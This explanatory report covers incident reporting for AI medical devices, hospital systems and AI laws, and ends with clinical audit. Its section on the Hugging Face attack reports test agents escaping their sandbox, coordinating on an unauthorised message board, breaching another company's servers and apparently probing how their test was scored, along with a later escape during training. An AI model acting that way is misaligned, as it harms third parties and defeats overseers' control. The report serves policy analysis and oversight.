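The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. The four largest codes account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, so four devices could not have produced more than 82%. The intended figure may have been 5% of devices. In any case, the reports are highly concentrated, with a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor together accounting for 63% of them. The paper notes that the manufacturers of these two products may just be unusually diligent about reporting.

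Other studies also found that few AI devices have any reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports concerning only 36 of the 691 devices it examined. The other 655 may have been safe, little used, or used by people who did not recognise the devices' errors.

Many reports lack basic facts, and reports on AI devices are less complete than those on devices in general:

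| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(For the second row, the counts from Babic and colleagues, 610 of 943, give 65% for AI devices, which is still well above the figure for all devices.) The missing location is a particular problem for AI because a system that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients or scanners, and investigators cannot see this pattern if no report includes the location.

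The reports also contain little information about what caused the harm. Only two of the 943 recorded a death, and in both cases the family member who contacted the company did not blame the patient's glucose monitor. In another report, a patient whose heart analysis came back negative later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer recorded an injury but concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. That may be right, but the company was investigating its own product. Babic and colleagues would like an independent investigator to examine serious injuries and deaths before a report is submitted.

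A hazard can be serious even if few reports describe it. Only two reports involved a platform for monitoring patients remotely, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, although a similar failure could cause serious harm.

In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 MAUDE reports on devices that contain AI to establish how often AI was involved. They judged that 25.2% were possibly related to AI, and found too little information to decide on another 34.5%. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, or lower if some of the possible cases were not AI errors. This makes the total number of reports on AI devices a poor measure of how many AI errors occurred.

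Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia analysed problems in 266 events from MAUDE. According to the university's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems in acquiring the data the AI needed, while 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. About 16% of the events harmed a patient, and problems with how people used the devices were more prominent among these. The reports probably understate the algorithm's share because a wrong conclusion drawn from a sharp image is much harder to notice than a blurred image, although algorithm failures may also be rare.

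Reports from before and after a company adds AI to a product are hard to compare for the same reasons. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a news investigation, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Both how often the device is used and the share of events that get reported may have changed since. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* states that the reports lack information on how often people use a device and don't verify that the device caused the event.

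### Whether recalls confirm the reports

A recall may be stronger evidence than a report, because a company has decided that its product needs correcting or withdrawing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation.

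The researchers searched MAUDE and field safety notices from 18 European countries for earlier or accompanying signs of trouble. Manufacturers issue these notices to tell users about corrective action. Some devices had a recorded usage problem, meaning that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a problem and 31 of the 872 without one.

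After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that devices with usage problems had 3.33 times the hazard of recall (the rate at which devices not yet recalled are recalled). The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with no association or with a tenfold difference. Missing information about clinical studies had a weaker association, with a hazard ratio of 1.39 and an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The researchers reported both as associated with higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

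The model's predictions for particular kinds of device are even more uncertain. For a typical radiology device with no clinical study and a usage problem in a European notice, the predicted chance of recall within a year is 48.8%. The interval runs from 9.8% to 98.3%, so a hospital could hardly base a purchasing decision on it.

Devices with problems in both MAUDE and the European notices had the highest recall rate, at 8 out of 16. However, the MAUDE reports, notices and recalls may not be independent. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, treats American recalls as roughly equivalent to the field safety corrective actions that European notices announce. If a company corrects a fault in both the US and Europe, the same decision can produce both a recall and a notice. The company may also have filed the MAUDE report. The model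 records only whether a problem was ever reported for a device, not whether the report came before the recall, so it cannot show that notices give early warning.

Surveillance may also have missed many devices that later needed action. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in either source. Some matches could have been missed because records were linked by manufacturer and device names, which can vary.

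AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an earlier study that found more recalls. It covered 950 devices authorised through November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, whereas Ren and colleagues found usage problems most often. These categories can overlap. For example, in the data that Babic and colleagues examined, one glucose monitor user got a false reading after using expired test strips, which a reviewer could class as a measurement error or a usage problem.

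### What hospitals find in their own reports

AI scribes generally do not have FDA authorisation as medical devices, so the FDA's reporting duties do not cover them. The main channel for reporting errors by scribes, and by many other AI tools hospitals use, is the hospital's own incident reporting system.

Pennsylvania collects incident reports from hospitals across the state. Its Patient Safety Authority searched them for mentions of AI and found very few that described AI as a cause or contributing factor (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, 2025). In most of the reports, AI had detected a problem or been used to try to prevent one. For example, it flagged findings on scans that a human had missed, or warned staff that a patient was about to get out of bed, though they often could not reach the patient before a fall. In one of the few cases where AI contributed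 to the problem, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were late to identify an urgent finding.

The authority explains why its search could have missed cases. Staff may not know that a product contains AI, or may not realise that it contributed to the event. The search would also miss reports that describe what happened without using the term "AI" or naming the software. If a doctor follows a poor recommendation, the error may be discovered only much later, when nobody connects it with the software. The authority also worked from a limited sample of reports.

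In a survey published in August 2026 by ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, 31% of 124 respondents said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. AI scribes were the tools respondents had encountered most often.

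Nine percent of the 124 respondents is about 11 people. The survey cannot show how often AI makes mistakes, because the respondents were not a random sample and ECRI did not count how often each used AI. The most informative result may be that 35% were unsure whether they had encountered an AI error, since most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance and so were better placed than most staff to hear of one.

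In the same announcement, ECRI added a route for AI errors and near misses to its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports on medical technology since 1972. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which addresses the lack of feedback that discourages hospital staff from reporting. ECRI can also warn other hospitals and the manufacturer. ECRI complains that American health care has no central mechanism for tracking AI errors. It has an interest in more reporting because it runs the network, but its complaint is consistent with the scattered evidence above. The federal government had considered something similar. AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024) invited comments on a national programme, to be run with patient safety organizations under an executive order.

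### How an AI error becomes a usable report

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a drug allergy out of a note. For the hospital to learn about the scribe from an incident report, a clinician has to notice the omission, blame it on the scribe, file a report and label the report as involving AI. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each applies only to errors that have passed the previous step:

noticed × blamed on the AI × filed × labelled as AI

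0.5 × 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026

Of 1,000 errors, clinicians would notice 500 and attribute 150 of them to the scribe. They would report about 52 of those 150 and label 26 of those reports as involving AI. Only about 2.6% of the errors would therefore become usable reports, even though each of the four steps has a probability of at least 30%.

Some of these numbers may be too high. The 0.35 matches the share of harm events that American hospitals captured in the inspector general's second study, which counted other kinds of surveillance as well as staff reports. The share of errors that clinicians notice could also be lower. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors research at the MedStar Health hospital group and co-wrote the study of 429 MAUDE reports, described simulations in which physicians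 answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts. He said that when a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. If clinicians noticed only a quarter of the scribe's errors, the share that became usable reports would fall to 1.3%.

Hospitals and regulators have proposed remedies for different steps. The third column below shows the share of errors that would become usable reports if a remedy made that step perfect and left the others unchanged.

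| Step | Illustrative probability | Result if this step were perfect | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.5 | 5.3% | Checking samples of notes against recordings |
| Blamed on the AI | 0.3 | 8.8% | Telling staff which tools use AI and marking the text they write |
| Filed | 0.35 | 7.5% | Short forms, confidentiality and feedback |
| Labelled as AI | 0.5 | 5.3% | An AI field in the reporting form |

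The most popular remedy, an AI field on the reporting form, acts mainly on the last step. MedStar has one, and Duke Health, a North Carolina hospital group with more than 100 algorithms, is introducing one. Ratwani calls it a "weak solution" because a nurse or doctor who does not connect a problem with AI will not tick the box. In the example, a perfect field would only double the number of usable reports, from 26 to about 52. It might help a little more than that, since a question about AI could prompt staff to consider whether AI played a part. If it also doubled the probability that they blame the AI, from 0.3 to 0.6, about 10.5% of errors would become usable reports. The Patient Safety Authority has asked Pennsylvania hospitals to write "AI" and the product's name in their reports, which acts on the same step but relies on staff remembering to do it.

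Medicare now rewards clinicians for adding a reporting field for events attributable to AI. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System adjusts their payments partly according to the improvement activities they complete, and CMS's *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet* lists a new activity on patient safety in the use of AI. The activity counts from 2026 and first affects payments in 2028. It requires this field, a procedure for identifying harm linked to AI, and another for preventing a repeat, according to *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, a page from MDinteractive, a company that helps clinicians submit their data. The procedures should "ideally" include near misses, but this is not required.

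A clinic can meet the first requirement with a field that no one uses. The definition of AI covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. Staff therefore do not have to work out whether a product contains AI, but the new category could fill with faults in ordinary software. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a further activity, to start in 2027, that would reward policies for evaluating and monitoring AI tools. According to HCC Buddy (2026), one of its examples is clinician review of AI-generated notes. Medicare has since released its final rule for 2027, which adopts most of the proposed policies unchanged, according to MDinteractive. Reviewing notes acts on the first step, but the simulations Ratwani describes suggest that review alone will miss many errors.

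In addition to using a flag, Duke has clinicians who understand AI help review the reports, and it keeps a separate inbox for problems that don't seem to threaten safety. Such reviewers can catch some of what staff miss at the second step. In the example, if staff reported 35% of the errors they noticed, whether or not they blamed the scribe, the hospital would have 175 reports. A reviewer who knew which clinics used the scribe could look for signs of its involvement in the reports that don't mention AI. The inbox can collect staff complaints that a tool is useless, which the FDA's system tends to miss.

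The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health care and technology organisations, favour voluntary reporting. *Part 6 of the “Preparing for Joint Commission AI Certification” series* quotes guidance that voluntary reports would help hospitals learn from one another without regulation that might stifle innovation. Like ECRI's confidential route, this approach aims mostly to get staff to report the errors they notice. It may well make them franker, as it does with other incidents. But confidentiality cannot help a doctor report an error she has not noticed, and a hospital that would rather not look for problems can decline to take part.

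Manufacturers may also have a financial reason not to look for errors. Ratwani notes that suppliers' contracts for electronic health records typically leave hospitals liable for mistakes, and he sees the same happening with AI. He wants suppliers to share responsibility for safety problems they contribute to. A supplier that had to pay for its scribe's errors would have more reason to make them easy to spot and report.

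Even if only 2.6% of errors lead to a usable report, reporting can reveal an error that keeps recurring. Nicoleta Economou, who leads the evaluation and governance of AI at Duke, points out that AI can repeat one mistake across many patients and clinicians. If an AI scribe made the same error 100 times, and each error had an independent 2.6% chance of leading to a usable report, the chance of at least one report would be about 93%. After 10 errors, it would be about 23%. A hospital could therefore use reports to detect common faults if it took the first report seriously.

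The calculation fails for errors that are difficult to notice, because the chances of each case being reported are then not independent. If clinicians consistently overlook one kind of omission, the hundredth case is no more likely to produce a report than the first. Pennsylvania's newsletter describes a case that did not involve AI, in which a nurse realised that her pager was not receiving heart alarms. She tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none of them worked either. The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed because nothing alerted staff to the missing alarms.

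MedStar is therefore working towards regular tests of its AI tools. Ratwani compares them to the test that the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospital safety, already runs on hospitals' prescribing software. To test an AI scribe without depending on a busy clinician to notice what is missing, a tester could play a recorded consultation in which the patient mentions an allergy, and then check whether the allergy appears in the note.

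## Incident reporting for AI beyond healthcare

A nurse who suspects that an AI scribe has made a mistake can fill in her hospital's incident form, but someone harmed by a chatbot, or by software that screens job applicants, usually has no such form. For years the main records of these incidents were public databases that researchers and volunteers compiled, largely from news stories. The European Union (EU) and a few American states have now passed laws requiring some AI companies to report serious incidents, but most countries have not. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

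### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Other industries have collected incident reports for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They were looking for lessons for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that people use for many different tasks. In their framework, anyone setting up a reporting system has to make seven choices:

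| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning how to prevent a repeat, or holding someone accountable |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, their employees, users, victims, other outsiders, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or a harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or required by law |
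| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing it with other bodies, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action |

In a safety incident, an AI system harms people or property, while in a security incident, an outsider attacks the system. Most existing reporting systems were not built to record rights incidents, which include discrimination and violations of civil liberties.

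It matters who reports incidents, because no single group sees them all. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). US hospitals captured only 35% of harm events in the inspector general's second study. Some of the gap exists because a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a drug error. The FAA also receives these reports through one main system and at least ten others, so if one person doesn't report a collision, someone else still may.

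AI companies can search their own logs for signs of trouble, whereas hospitals mostly cannot search conversations on a ward. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim describe, 81% of consumers who reported problems with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Someone who has trouble with an AI app will probably complain to the company that runs it, which may not have built the underlying model. Unless that company passes the complaint on, neither the model's developer nor a regulator will hear about it.

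A reporting duty must also clearly define what to report. When American rules were vague about which documents car makers had to hand over about safety defects, some manufacturers denied that a defect existed or that it concerned safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. If the definition is too broad, product complaints swamp the reports that matter.

Proposals for voluntary AI reporting most often copy the FAA's schemes, especially the confidential one that NASA runs for pilots and air traffic controllers. That scheme has received over two million reports. The Federal Railroad Administration also copied it and asked NASA to run the railroad version, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

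Wei and Heim think an AI reporting scheme could fail to attract companies, as the rail scheme did. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. The FAA also runs some of its voluntary schemes in partnership with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so their cases show what lasting systems look like better than why they last. The rail scheme is a useful contrast because it failed to attract companies despite sharing much of aviation's design.

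### Why few systems serve both learning and accountability

Learning and accountability are hard to combine in AI incident reporting, much as they are in hospitals. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both goals because the two often require opposite designs. Systems built for learning are usually voluntary, protect the reporter's identity and promise not to punish anyone. Those built for accountability are usually mandatory, and the regulator that receives the reports can act on them.

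Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, deletes a customer's files the day after an engineer switched off a safeguard because it slowed the agent down. The company restores the files from a backup. Other companies would need to know about the safeguard to learn from the incident, but if the incident report could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably remove that detail.

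Aviation separates voluntary from mandatory reporting. NASA, which has no power over airlines, collects voluntary reports and removes identifying details. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use these reports in enforcement. Separate rules require airlines to report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may also need two systems, one for voluntary sharing between companies and one through which the public can report harm to a regulator that can order an audit. Another reason not to have a regulator run the voluntary system, they note, is that a large number of reports can make the regulator look bad, so it has an incentive not to ask for them.

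### What the law requires AI companies to report

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both define reportable incidents mainly by the harm they cause:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National authorities | Not covered |
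| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | The same serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 (the largest models) | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority | Only through the clause on deception |

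Article 73 covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for some of these systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, the deadlines in Article 73 will probably rarely apply. The Act lets companies send an incomplete first report and add to it later, so the authorities don't need to know the full cause before deciding whether to respond.

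SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only a few companies have reached. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident.

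New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in 2027. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text adopts California's definition. Illinois has passed a similar law. Researchers disagree about whether China has an AI incident reporting requirement. Wei and Heim count its 2023 rule requiring companies to report illegal content produced by generative AI, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026.

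None of these laws imposes a general duty to report near misses. If an AI system is about to shut down a power station and an engineer stops it in time, the EU's rules require no report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events, so companies may keep most of the useful evidence to themselves. Several industries run near-miss reporting schemes, usually voluntary, and safety researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

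The public will see little of what companies do report. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for those authorities to combine or publish them. In California, developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see them, but their copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 Cal OES will publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). No authority appears to have published even a count of the reports received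 under these laws.

California's law therefore combines features usually found in separate systems: legal deadlines and penalties, which suit accountability, and confidential reports to an agency that mainly handles emergencies, which suit learning. But because the reports are confidential, other developers cannot learn from them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence on AI risks for future policy, and that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

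### Harm that does not fit the legal triggers

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested how well such triggers work on real cases. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on the EU and California rules and on older systems in public health and finance. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, escalating five, marking two for an alert and discarding three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

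The criteria worked well for single, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but were harder to apply to harm that builds up gradually. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images of people per hour. Any one image might rate as a minor incident, but the total harm was severe. This case met the criteria only because they group incidents that share a cause. SB 53 has no provision for grouping, and the EU AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but does not specify how to detect it. EU rules for financial firms already require them to combine related computer failures when deciding whether to report.

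In other cases there is no distinct event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no clear date from which to count a 15-day reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. An AI company would report an unusual change in the frequency or severity of a harm. Regulators would first need companies to define the harm in the same way, which they currently do not.

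Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria but not the laws, which they criticized from reading the texts. The texts support their criticisms. For example, SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A breach that exposed 10,000 people's data and caused them documented psychological harm would fall far below that threshold.

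### Public databases of AI incidents

Until official reports appear, researchers mostly rely on public databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide what to include. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, described in 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news and classifies what it finds. The OECD defines an incident as actual harm and lists potential dangers separately as hazards.

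What these databases contain depends on what the news covers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A fatal self-driving car crash will almost certainly appear, but software that slightly underpays thousands of benefit claimants may not, especially if the claimants never learn that software calculated their payments. In their perspective piece *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many serious AI failures look so much like ordinary work that the people affected overlook them. Journalists are unlikely to hear of such failures either.

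News stories also rarely explain why a system failed. The developer may know, but most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society groups, not AI companies. Wei and Heim contrast this database with one on dam safety incidents, which draws on government programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections.

Counts of entries are hard to interpret because one entry may describe a single death or a problem affecting thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged someone in the United States towards suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries represented two cases, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025, so a researcher could report either a sixfold rise in entries or a rise of more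 than 5,000-fold in cases. Six of the 2025 entries described individual people and three described safety tests. The other three summarised wider problems, and one of these drew on an OpenAI statement about its users, so nearly all the increase in cases probably came from a few broad statements.

### Estimating use and harm separately

Even with perfect definitions, a count of AI incidents, like a count of hospital reports, depends on exposure and the share of incidents captured, so it cannot show whether a system has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating total harm and exposure separately in two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown.

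Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next, while use of the system triples:

change in incidents ÷ change in use = (200 ÷ 100) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

The number of incidents has doubled, but incidents per use have fallen by a third. A company needs the rate per use to decide whether its safeguards work, while a service that helps victims has to plan for the total number of incidents.

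This calculation assumes that the capture rate stayed the same. Suppose instead that the database captured half of all incidents in the first year but only a quarter in the second. The true numbers would then be 200 and 800:

(800 ÷ 200) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33

Incidents per use would have risen by a third. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because a constant bias cancels out. A database that always misses nine incidents in ten still gives the right trend. But the bias may change. A famous lawsuit can prompt other victims to come forward, which raises the count even if the chatbot has not changed.

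They begin by asking a precise question in a fixed form, which is how many harmful events occur per year among a certain group that does a certain thing. They then put the problem into one of four categories. If use and harm per use are both rising, the problem is "escalating" and needs urgent attention. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, as in the first calculation above, the problem is "mitigating", because safeguards may be working. If use is falling but harm per use is rising, the harm is "concentrating" among the remaining users. If both are falling, it is "receding". An analyst who cannot estimate harm or use to within a factor of about 100 should not classify the problem.

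Exposure is often the weaker of the two estimates because companies rarely publish how much people use their systems, and this can make the incident rate very uncertain. Suppose the incident counts of 100 and 200 are exact and the best estimate is that use tripled, but each year's usage figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent and the factor of two marks a 95% range, incidents per use could have changed by anything from a 75% fall to a 78% rise, so the analyst could not tell whether the rate had risen or fallen.

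Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions and records how many miles the cars drive themselves. Abraham and colleagues used these official records to check what the AI Incident Database could show on its own. The database gave them 75 incidents for July 2014 to February 2025, with none in more than half of the months. The incidents appeared in it an average of 170 days late. The researchers concluded that statistical models based on press reports were inadequate for measuring risk, although experts could use them to help judge whether a problem was spreading or under control.

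Other AI systems have no record of use comparable to mileage. To estimate the use of deepfake software, the same researchers counted bookmarks on eight projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and assumed that each bookmark lost half its value every two years. A bookmark does not show that anyone made a deepfake, let alone used one for fraud.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was a safety incident for OpenAI and a security incident for Hugging Face. Many industries report the two types separately, so under their rules the two companies might have reported their parts of the event to different places.

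Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not say that its models were responsible until days later, KQED reported.

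The agents' dealings with one another became public on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside groups each published an account. The outside groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its servers alone.

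The investigators also differed on why the agents did it. Hugging Face's team believed the agents were looking for material such as model solutions to the test. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. If METR is right, locking away the answers would do little to stop such agents.

METR described its own investigation as brief, and the outside groups presumably depended on OpenAI for records of what the agents had done. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The board has no regulatory power, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, which Wei and Heim think makes companies more willing to cooperate.

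California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had publicly reported only 27 by then. If both figures are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out.

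The lawsuit also shows why learning and accountability are hard to combine. The state is using information that OpenAI gave its investigators to support a claim for $2,500 per violation. Other companies may therefore tell investigators no more than the law requires. But without an investigation, the larger number might never have come out.

California's reporting law played no part in this. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. When the governor signed the law, the Los Angeles Times gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI as examples of what companies would have to report, and this incident involved both. But the clause on loss of control requires a death or injury, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

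The clause on deceiving the developer is harder to rule out. It applies if a model evades its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to incidents in which companies lose control of AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he published on 18 November include widening incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has also asked California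 to strengthen it, The Next Web reports.

In response to the attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and monitoring agents more closely. But the complaint alleges that on 20 September, after this announcement, another agent got out during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in.

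### Whether reporting has reduced harm from AI

No study appears to have shown that AI incident reporting reduces harm. The closest evidence concerns data breaches. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

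Complaints measure harm imperfectly, but they come from consumers rather than the reporting system. The Welsh psychiatric hospital where incidents fell had no such independent measure. Kesari's result also suggests that the threat of exposure changed companies' behaviour, possibly by deterring careless security. It therefore supports reporting as a form of accountability, but offers little evidence on whether companies learn from one another's reports.

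A similar study of AI may be easiest with self-driving cars, because researchers can calculate collisions per mile driven. They would need to compare places that required reports with similar places that did not, since improvements in the cars' software may lower the collision rate whether or not companies report anything. The comparison will be harder for the most advanced AI models. The laws cover only a few companies, which sell the same models in states with and without a reporting duty, and California's annual summary will not name the company behind each incident.

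## How clinical audit and inspection work and what trials show

Clinical audit can find failures that staff never noticed or reported. Researchers have tested it in hundreds of randomised trials, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for incident reporting. Hardly any such trials have tested inspection by an outside body, which is the closer model for an independent audit of an AI system.

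### One turn of the audit cycle

To check whether its patients receive antibiotics in the hour before an operation, a surgical ward first chooses a standard, preferably one that research has linked to fewer infections. Paul Lembcke, who exposed the misleading pathology reports that Donabedian described, wanted audit criteria to be objective, verifiable, specific, acceptable, uniform across hospitals and relevant to patients' outcomes. According to Ivers and Foy, these six principles are still broadly in use. When Lembcke showed surgeons in one hospital how their pelvic operations compared, the number of unjustified operations fell.

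Next, the ward defines its measure precisely enough that two people reading the same chart would give the same answer. Staff have to decide whether the hour ends at the first cut or when the patient enters the operating theatre, and whether to count patients who were already taking antibiotics. They also need a rule for charts with no recorded time. Leaving those charts out could make the ward's results look better than they are, because a hurried team may forget both to give the drug and to fill in the chart.

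The ward then samples patients, either at random or consecutively, because someone who picks charts by hand may pick the tidy ones. If 35 of 50 patients received the drug in time, compliance is 70%. With so few patients, the ward's true rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 83%.

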